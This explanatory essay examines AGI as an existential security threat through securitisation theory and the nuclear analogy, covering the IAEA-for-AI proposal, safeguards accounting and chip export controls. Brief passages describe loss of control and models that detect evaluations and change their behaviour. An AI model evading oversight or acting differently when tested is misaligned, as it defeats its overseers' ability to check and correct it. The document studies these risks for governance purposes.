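# AGI as an existential threat: security policy and the nuclear comparison

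## What it means to treat AGI as a threat to survival and a matter of security

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ in detail. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, requires performance at or beyond human proficiency in many unlike fields, while Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, requires only human-level cognitive abilities. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, although since September 2026 the US government has also used the word much more loosely for AI in general. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and officials have described such systems as a threat to human survival. Many of them have also called for measures that states usually reserve for war or nuclear weapons, such as export controls, state crash programmes,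 threats of sabotage, treaties and hotlines.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, date the concept to the early twenty-first century and point to a 2002 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, covers only dangers that people create, ranging from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. Those who see such a danger in AGI often have in mind a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. They reason that developers train a system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot be certain that it will pursue the goals they intended. If it also outperforms them at planning and programming, they may discover the error too late to switch it off. A separate worry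 is misuse, since a person might use a capable and obedient system to design a biological weapon.

Whether any system of late 2026 qualifies as AGI is disputed, and the evidence is mixed. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, a research organisation that compares AI systems with skilled people, reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. METR does not consider its present tests reliable beyond that length. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed, based on its own measurements, to have an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the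 original authors rejected both results.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

A minister who calls something a threat to survival is usually also asking for permission to do something about it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built a theory on that observation in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They became known as the Copenhagen School because they worked at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. As the Cold War ended, scholars disagreed over whether security studies should stay focused on armies or also cover poverty, migration and the environment. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, recount that Wæver thought the field would keep widening until all of politics counted as security. He thought it more useful to ask how a problem comes to count as a security problem.

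His answer draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that speaking is sometimes a way of acting. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. Similarly, a leader who declares that the nation's survival is at stake moves the issue out of ordinary politics, where opponents object and departments weigh costs, and into an area where the government may claim emergency powers. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics.

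Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the parts of securitisation, with page references to the 1998 book. The securitising actor makes the claim, and is generally someone with authority, such as a minister, though lobbyists and pressure groups can do it too. The referent object is what the actor presents as threatened and as having a legitimate claim to survive. It is often the state, but it may be an industry, a religious community or the climate. The claim must be existential, meaning that the referent object will not survive unless the threat is dealt with now. The audience may be the public or a narrower group of legislators, generals or business leaders. The extraordinary measure is something that normal rules and procedures would not allow.

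Making the claim is only a securitising move. Securitisation succeeds when the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measure, and some moves fail. A dire front-page warning is a move, and so is an emergency bill that never gets out of committee. Max gives an AI example that was unresolved when he wrote. US officials presented Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, and the outcome depended on whether European firms, publics and policymakers would believe them or trust their own good experience with the equipment.

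Acceptance is hard to observe, which is a weakness of the theory. Later scholars complained that the original version gave the audience too small a role, and Baele and Thomson add that scholars of securitisation rarely explain how they chose the speeches they analyse. It helps to look beyond speeches to whether a government did something it would otherwise have lacked the power or the votes to do. Even that is imperfect evidence, because a government may restrict a technology for commercial advantage and claim afterwards that survival was at stake.

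The Covid-19 pandemic shows the full sequence. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were at war, and in the same week Boris Johnson announced measures unprecedented since the Second World War. Baele and Thomson identify the leaders as the securitising actors, their citizens as the audience, and the nation, the welfare state and individual people as the referent objects. Curfews and lockdowns followed, and in the United States Donald Trump ordered two cabinet secretaries on 2 April 2020 to coordinate the production of medical supplies. Critics in several countries asked for more parliamentary scrutiny. Sweden faced the same virus but resisted the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility, so the danger does not by itself determine how a state treats it. The death toll does not determine it either. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic accidents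 kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet no government has suspended civil rights to prevent traffic deaths.

A securitised threat can be real or invented, and securitisation theory does not address which. Someone can believe that AGI may well kill everyone and still doubt that emergency politics is the way to prevent it.

Ordinary regulation doesn't require a claim that survival is at stake. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) give the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have long faced similar requirements. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think securitisation would probably be necessary before a government or an international agency could register, monitor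 and control every AI system above some level of capability.

They place a middle category, risk-based securitisation, between emergency and routine. Here officials still treat AI as a special security problem, but they talk about conditions that could lead to harm and ask for precautions and safety margins. They don't name an enemy or claim a right to secrecy or unconstrained action. The evidence comes from 25 American texts by government bodies, scientific and technical organisations and the press, which the two authors coded by theme. In the 2023 executive order, regulation accounts for 20.32% of all codings and militarisation for 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise the president and Congress, regulation accounts for 3.34% and militarisation for 10.67%, and the report refers to China 696 times. The two authors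 favour the explanation that an institution's mandate shapes how it talks. Counting themes shows what the speakers claimed, but not whether anybody accepted it.

The Copenhagen School itself distrusted securitisation. Wæver held that it weakens democracy and feeds the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot tell whether it means to attack, and everyone ends up less safe. He preferred desecuritisation where possible, which means returning an issue to normal bargaining. Critics have replied that some dangers, such as climate change, are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment. The research on HIV/AIDS that Baele and Thomson summarise offers some support for both views. Calling the epidemic a security threat could move it up the agenda and bring in funding. It also encouraged national responses rather than international cooperation, and shifted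 work from civil society towards military and intelligence organisations. Anyone who wants governments to treat AGI as an emergency faces the same trade-off.

### Humanity or the nation

Most securitisation concerns states. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) restates the Copenhagen School's earlier view that states and similar groups easily cast one another as threats, whereas claims on behalf of individuals or the whole world have trouble finding an audience. Humanity has no obvious enemy to define itself against. It also has no government, so whoever speaks for it must persuade several governments that already distrust each other.

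The two authors nevertheless thought their school had neglected what happens above the level of the state, and introduced the term macrosecuritisation for securitisation whose referent object is larger than a state, such as humanity. A macrosecuritisation also organises smaller security claims beneath it. In *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, Kristensen and Mortensgaard describe how the planetary threat of climate change shaped how people came to see the ice sheet as a danger, both in Greenland and on distant coasts.

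*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) finds that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. This failure is compatible with their influence on perceptions if people can come to see a danger as planetary without their governments accepting emergency measures against it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, drawing on later work by Sears, suspect that attempts to macrosecuritise AI could also fail if great powers put their own security first.

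Both referent objects appear in their American texts. Scientists and technical experts mostly speak for humanity, as in the 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leopold Aschenbrenner speaks for the "free world" in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), with the United States as its representative and China as the main rival. Those who speak for humanity do not always demand emergency powers. Three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, warn of catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity but mainly call for technical research and prudent international governance, which is closer to the language of risk management.

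These texts refer to two different threats. The threat of collapse is the danger that advanced AI destroys or permanently disempowers human society, whoever builds it. The threat from a rival state is the danger that another state gains a decisive advantage from advanced AI. Speakers can shift between the two while using the same words, as in "We must not lose control of AGI." An AI researcher may mean humanity by "we", and the ability to correct or stop a machine by "control". She sees her own country's laboratories as part of the danger and thinks a slower pace or a common limit would make everyone safer. A defence official may mean the nation by "we", and may fear that a foreign government will gain control of the technology. He sees his country's laboratories as its defence and fears that they will slow down. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introductory text, recommends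 asking of any such claim whose security is at issue, from what, and by whom. The researcher and the official would both agree with the sentence but answer these questions differently.

The audience that must be convinced also depends on the referent object, the thing said to be under threat. A claim about a rival can succeed by convincing one country's legislature and public, and the rival's denials may even help. A claim about collapse has to convince the rival too, because a limit that binds only one side does not restrict the system the other side builds.

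Some measures nevertheless protect against both threats, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list several. The US government could require AI companies to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone with a copy can run it. Even if the government only wanted to stop China from copying the models, the same protection would keep them from terrorists. A state that makes its developers build in safeguards against biological weapons for its own sake also protects its neighbours. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells infer that the choice of referent object matters less than how the actor frames the threat and what measures follow. This seems right for theft and terrorism, which are bad on either reading, but is less convincing for the pace of development, where they themselves expect a government intent on beating its rival to spend more and take less care.

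### The nuclear precedents

Most measures proposed for AGI have a model in the nuclear age. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. From then on, each superpower had to think about a weapon that endangered everyone and that its chief rival also had.

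Three arrangements from the decades that followed come up often in discussions of AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, they receive access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Mutual assured destruction is a condition in which each rival can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither gains by striking first.

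These arrangements address different fears. The treaty and the agency aim to keep the bomb from spreading to more states, a policy known as non-proliferation. Mutual assured destruction concerns a rival that already has the bomb, and to the extent that it works, it does so by leaving both sides vulnerable. None of these arrangements removed the risk of catastrophe. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats the bomb as a cautionary tale of how states adopt an existentially dangerous technology and then cannot give it up, and concludes that relying on nuclear weapons leads to catastrophe in the long run.

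Hatz has reviewed the small literature on how far any of this carries over to AI. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that paired AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "atoms for peace", and followed up the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War arms races. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without going into a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed that existing law cover particular uses of AI, such as weapons. She sorted the remaining 43 works into four problem areas.

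Some writers study the years when physicists knew that an atomic bomb was possible but nobody had built one. During that time, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret. Katja Grace, who examined the episode, credits him with limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord is more sceptical of secrecy because Soviet spies infiltrated the wartime bomb project. He infers that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they reach powerful systems, because rivals close behind would leave them little time for it.

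The next area Hatz covers is international security and strategy. Most writers in this area reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Stafford and colleagues therefore combine the nuclear security dilemma with the economics of patent races. In their model, investment in safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Competition is also particularly dangerous in the model when the competitors are closely matched.

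The third area is work on international institutions and agreements, where the difficulty is verification. Software is harder to inspect than uranium, which can be weighed, because it is intangible, changes quickly, and may have both civilian and military uses. Mauricio Baker, who studied how inspectors verified nuclear arms control, thinks the problem is manageable if inspectors focus on physical inputs such as chips and governments develop the methods and institutions in advance.

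The last area, domestic safety regulation, takes most of its comparisons from nuclear power stations and hardly any from bombs. Writers in this area want developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, as operators of nuclear plants must, and they look to nuclear liability law for ways to pay for a catastrophe. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic. The group also says the least about survival, and most of its proposals would pass as ordinary regulation.

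Critics of the analogy point to many differences between AI and nuclear technology. Private companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. AI also develops faster and is harder to monitor, and its risks have not produced the kind of consensus that followed Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, because authors who draw it seldom need the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing precisely how AI's situation differs. It also provides warnings, since if an inspection regime that works for uranium would fail for software, it is useful to know that before building one. Finally, it widens the range of options. Leaders in the 1940s seriously discussed handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, which makes similar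 ideas for AI harder to dismiss as naive.

Her argument holds for the uses she describes, but her sample limits what it can establish. The 43 works are by people who already thought nuclear history held useful lessons and who had a recommendation to make. Reviewing them can show what the comparison is good for, but it reveals little about how often the comparison misleads. Some of these writers raise that worry themselves, because nuclear weapons appeared only once and nobody can rerun that single case with different decisions. Another difficulty is that the wider range of options includes proposals with very different aims. Hatz lists both an oversight body like the IAEA and a government effort like the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

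## The 2023 extinction statement and the proposal for an IAEA for AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed by the day it came out. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

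Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The Chinese signatures matter because people on both sides of a rivalry have to believe the warning, although professors do not speak for their governments.

In securitisation theory, the statement was an unfinished move because the signatories named a threat, extinction, and implied a referent object, humanity, but asked for no particular measure. That probably made it easier for people who favoured different policies to sign. The comparison with nuclear war was also partly optimistic. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argued in the press release that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort for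 AI.

Some nuclear specialists thought the comparison misleading from the start. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, traces the image of a sudden, all-or-nothing catastrophe to the early Cold War. It proposes nuclear winter as a better parallel, because AI may do its damage through uncertain chains of disruption in global systems. The choice of parallel affects what kind of institution makes sense, because inspectors can look for the ingredients of a bomb before anyone uses it, but it is much less clear what they would look for to prevent a slow series of disruptions.

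### From a sentence to an agency

The proposal for an agency is slightly older than the statement. Earlier that May, Altman had told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts this in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* and goes on to question how people use such precedents. On 22 May, Altman and two colleagues set out the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find projects to inspect.

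The three men proposed building this regime in stages. Companies would adopt parts of it voluntarily, then individual countries would impose it, and the international body would follow. That body would deal only with existential risk and leave each country to decide other questions, such as what an AI system may say. Models well below the threshold would need no licences or audits. They rejected an outright halt to superintelligence because it would require something like global surveillance and might fail even then. But an agency would also need much of that surveillance to find every project above a threshold, so the two options differ less than OpenAI suggested.

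António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea within weeks. He told reporters in June that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one, according to Reuters' *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, also supported the idea. In July the Security Council held its first debate on AI, and Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls for a new UN entity. He based the UN's mandate on the Charter's promise to protect succeeding generations, so his referent object was humanity. He named three possible models: the IAEA, which inspects; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses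 research.

The bodies the UN has set up for AI so far most resemble the climate panel. Guterres began with an advisory body, which he presented in *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed, and it assesses the evidence on AI's effects (Gokmen, 2026, *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay*). Governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance and plan to meet again in New York in May 2027 (dpa-AFX, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*). The panel has warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but neither it nor the Dialogue has inspectors.

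Guterres asked for more in November 2026, shortly before the end of his term. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he urged states at a summit in Barbados to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. The next day he asked the Security Council for common ways to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because the makers of these technologies were held accountable. His nuclear comparison is with the safety of power stations, a less dramatic precedent than the control of nuclear weapons.

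Others still make the original comparison. Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) reports that Hassabis held up the IAEA as a guide in a 2025 interview, then argues against him. A candidate to succeed Guterres has also made the comparison, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). OpenAI's recent work on governance has concentrated on the national stage of its 2023 plan. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework for the United States, with CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, as its main safety institution.

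### How safeguards work, and what an AI inspector would measure

A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and begins by declaring its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. The agreement binds the state, which then requires its plant operators, including private ones, to keep records. An AI agency could work through governments in the same way. Developers would declare their large data centres, training runs above the threshold, and finished models.

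The agency then keeps accounts for each facility, much as an auditor does for a warehouse. Material doesn't vanish, so the amount missing at the end of a period is:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, it should end with 520 kg. A measured stock of 517 kg leaves 3 kg to explain. Some of any gap is measurement error, which can be serious at large plants. A one per cent error at a plant that processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year could leave 80 kg unaccounted for.

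The IAEA's accounting of nuclear material has no good counterpart for model weights. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The country that receives the copy may then run any number of further copies. For this reason, many proposals rely on counting chips, which are physical objects like uranium.

Inspectors check the accounts by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. They also seal containers and leave cameras running so that they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that plutonium and highly enriched uranium have unique signatures, and that routine inspections can detect minute amounts and expose secret work.

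The closest thing AI has to a seal is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could use it to confirm that a company is running the model she tested, but not to rule out other copies. The counterpart of a laboratory sample is a test of what the model can do, but a model can behave differently when tested, which uranium cannot. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. In his view, full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, gave the Geneva meeting a similar warning.

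The IAEA also uses a "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material should cause alarm. This is the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the official figure allows for losses in manufacture. Inspectors aim to detect a loss sooner when the material is closer to use in a weapon, within about a month for separated plutonium and a year for low-enriched uranium.

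Regulators have tried compute thresholds for AI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This threshold resembles the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material, but it is weaker evidence of danger. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb that can destroy a city, whoever holds it, and that amount hardly changes from year to year. The number of operations measures how much computation went into training, and better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. An AI agency would have to keep revising its threshold, and each revision would reopen the argument over who it covers.

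When inspectors find a breach, they report through the Director General to the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can find a state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both hold vetoes there. Trade could be another form of pressure. At the Barbados summit, Emmanuel Macron proposed making market access conditional on agreement to a set of AI security principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Nuclear exporters did something similar in 1974, when they listed items they would sell only under safeguards.

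### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

A state can leave a facility out of its declaration, and its accounts can still balance. This weakness became clear in Iraq. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors checked the sites that Iraq had declared while the government ran a covert weapons programme outside their view. The programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, and special UN teams destroyed it.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and quicker access, including to places a state has not declared as nuclear sites. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, compared nuclear technology and AI in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 and counted 140 states that had accepted the protocol. He thought large server clusters could also be located and observed, so a hidden AI project might be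 easier to find than a small enrichment plant. An inspector who found the building would still not know what the computers inside were doing.

In North Korea, inspectors did catch the breach. Their samples in 1992 indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The government refused a special inspection, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its weapons programme continues in violation of Security Council resolutions, as Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in September 2026 (Folha de Pernambuco, *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar*). Better measurement would not have stopped a government willing to accept the consequences.

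Iran shows how much a state can do while staying within the rules. The NPT allows enrichment for peaceful purposes, and Robichaud judges that Iran might have got a bomb if it had waited longer before starting secret work on the weapon itself. In 2023 Afina and Lewis counted the IAEA's work there as a success so far. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow in 2025. By September 2026 the agency had withdrawn its inspectors and, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power station, had done no verification on the ground for more than six months. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* also reports Grossi's warning that the agency had for over a year lacked continuity of knowledge of Iran's uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Once the chain of seals, cameras and records breaks, inspectors have to find the material and establish a new baseline.

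A gap like that would do more harm in AI because, unlike uranium that inspectors lose track of, a model could multiply and spread to several countries in one unsupervised afternoon.

Nuclear weapons spread slowly for reasons beyond inspection. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, yet only nine do today. Robichaud attributes this mainly to governments weighing the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and deciding against it. American and Soviet protection reduced their need for a bomb, export controls and the threat of sanctions made it harder and riskier to get, and a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons gradually developed. An AI agency would start without most of these conditions. A military alliance can give a state some of the security of having a bomb, but not the economic value of advanced AI.

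### Whether the analogy survives its critics

Horowitz and Kahn think that IAEA-style inspection is the wrong goal. They see the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Chips come closest in AI, but smugglers have reportedly brought large numbers of advanced ones into China, Chinese firms may eventually make their own, and more efficient methods reduce the need for them. Trained models are software, and companies often have commercial reasons to distribute them widely.

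Their objection about scope is that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the main strategic use of nuclear fission is a weapon. They also deny that there is a clear line between having AI and not having it. Even a crude atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They would rather rely on existing standard-setting bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Telecommunication Union.

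These arguments are strong objections to an agency for AI in general, but OpenAI proposed one for superintelligence and exempted systems far below that level. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would restore the sharp line, but they set it aside as ambiguous and unproven. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether superintelligence is coming. Someone who expects it soon can accept most of what Horowitz and Kahn write about today's AI and still want the agency. However, the point about copying applies to a superintelligent model as much as to any other.

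Afina and Lewis share the worry about software, and in 2023 they also saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, by contrast, had shown what the bomb could do before the IAEA was founded. They thought the talk of extinction distracted from existing harms, especially to minorities and people in developing countries. They suggested staged product approval like the FDA's and an international body like the IPCC. The UN panel's 2026 warning somewhat weakens their claim about evidence, since a body like the one they wanted now takes catastrophe seriously, but the warning is still a forecast and not a demonstration like Hiroshima.

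Guterres had acknowledged several of these difficulties when he welcomed the proposed agency in a speech to the Security Council. He said that powerful models were already widely available, that AI tools could cross borders with very little trace, and that private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. The lead held by private companies may be the most manageable difficulty, because nuclear safeguards already reach private plant operators through their governments. Doing the same for AI would require governments willing to confront their most valuable companies.

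Robichaud adds that nobody agrees which AI activities are unsafe, whereas nuclear inspectors know what a reactor accident is and which activities lead to a bomb. Separating military from peaceful AI would not be enough either, because a civilian system that escapes control is among safety researchers' greatest fears.

Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, replies that the line between peaceful and military nuclear use was never as clear as people now assume. Most proliferation crises centered on disagreements over where peaceful use ended. States reached the present thresholds through political, legal and technical negotiation and adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. The IAEA's founders also faced an uncertain future. Several leading figures thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and the agency was not created until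 more than a decade after the war.

Her reply answers the complaint that AI has no agreed threshold, since governments could negotiate one before they fully understand the technology. But a threshold would not make software countable. When governments argued for years about how far Iran should be allowed to enrich uranium, everyone could at least measure the percentage.

Röhrlich also observes that Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal, which led to the IAEA, had aims besides safety, and helped to legitimise nuclear technology and secure American leadership in it. OpenAI's proposal could be suspected of similar aims, because it would put the development of superintelligence under supervision while leaving the leading companies free to continue.

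### The bargain behind the inspections

The nuclear regime has also been in trouble for reasons unrelated to AI. NPT members review the treaty at regular conferences, and in spring 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, the immediate dispute was over language about Iran, but the underlying disagreement, over when and why states should give up their nuclear weapons, is decades old. She considers the treaty itself intact but other parts of the nuclear order weaker, including its ability to deal with new technologies such as AI. The failure did not cancel any inspections, because the IAEA's authority comes from its agreements with individual states.

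The dispute over disarmament bears directly on AI. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons under the NPT, and safeguards do not cover their military programmes. Robichaud notes that the regime limited the number of nuclear states much better than it limited what those states built. The United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. For AI, the threat of collapse comes chiefly from the leading developers, who are mostly in the United States and China. An agency that copied the NPT's exemption would inspect everyone except them. OpenAI's version, which covers any project above the threshold, would need the two leading powers to accept inspection by an international agency, which none of the five nuclear powers has accepted for its weapons.

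Countries without advanced AI would also want something in return, as the non-nuclear states did. Xinhua reported that participants in the Barbados summit proposed giving them a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of processors. The NPT included a similar offer of peaceful nuclear technology. A reactor can be put under safeguards when it is delivered, but an inspector has to examine the work running on a shared pool of processors to find out what is being trained there.

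## Export controls on AI chips and the comparison with fissile material

Compute governance means using control over AI hardware to influence who develops AI and under what conditions. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings, draw as much electricity as a town and come from a handful of factories. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022. These restrictions have lasted longer than any other government control on AI modelled on nuclear policy.

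### Chips and enriched uranium

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the usual case for starting with chips, which draws on work by Girish Sastry and colleagues. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs a physical site and a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip. It is quantifiable, because the number of operations can serve as a rough measure of capability.

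Few firms can make the chips. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants produced chips below 14 nanometres, and TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States dominated production. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines needed for the finest patterns.

Enrichment is the nuclear counterpart of the bottleneck in chipmaking. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Many countries have ore, but few have plants that can enrich it to that level. Similarly, sand is abundant, but very few companies can make it into advanced chips. In both cases suppliers can withhold the product, the equipment for making it, or both. Ansari also compares nuclear material accounting with a registry that would track each chip from the factory to its destruction, which he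 considers feasible in the near term.

The comparison weakens once a buyer has the chips. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, whereas Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* points out that advanced chips also analyse large data sets, generate graphics and solve optimisation problems, often without any AI. Testing a uranium sample shows how far it has been enriched, but examining a chip does not show whether it is used to recommend films or help design a weapon. However, chips become obsolete within years, so a country cut off from new ones sees its stock lose value, while uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

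A larger difference is that the number of chips needed for a given result keeps falling. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and each chip delivers 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. That is about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 chips.

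If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same result takes a third as much computation each year as it did the year before. After *t* years the developer needs 29,000 ÷ 3ᵗ chips, or about 9,600 after one year and 3,200 after two. The threefold rate is a reasonable but uncertain assumption. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Across that range, the developer could need anywhere from about 1,000 to 8,800 chips after two years.

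The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall this way. A skilled designer can use somewhat less, but the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity will not fall below 3 kg in two years.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts lower the compute threshold whenever a new model matches an older one with less computation. Regulators who began by monitoring a few companies' giant data centres would eventually have to monitor university clusters too.

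How much the decline matters depends on the threat. A state that fears a rival cares about the gap between them, and better algorithms help the state with more chips at least as much as the other. If the danger is a particular capability, such as the ability to escape human control, the decline eventually brings it within reach of anyone with a modest cluster. Chip controls can delay that but cannot prevent it on their own.

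### Chips for Peace

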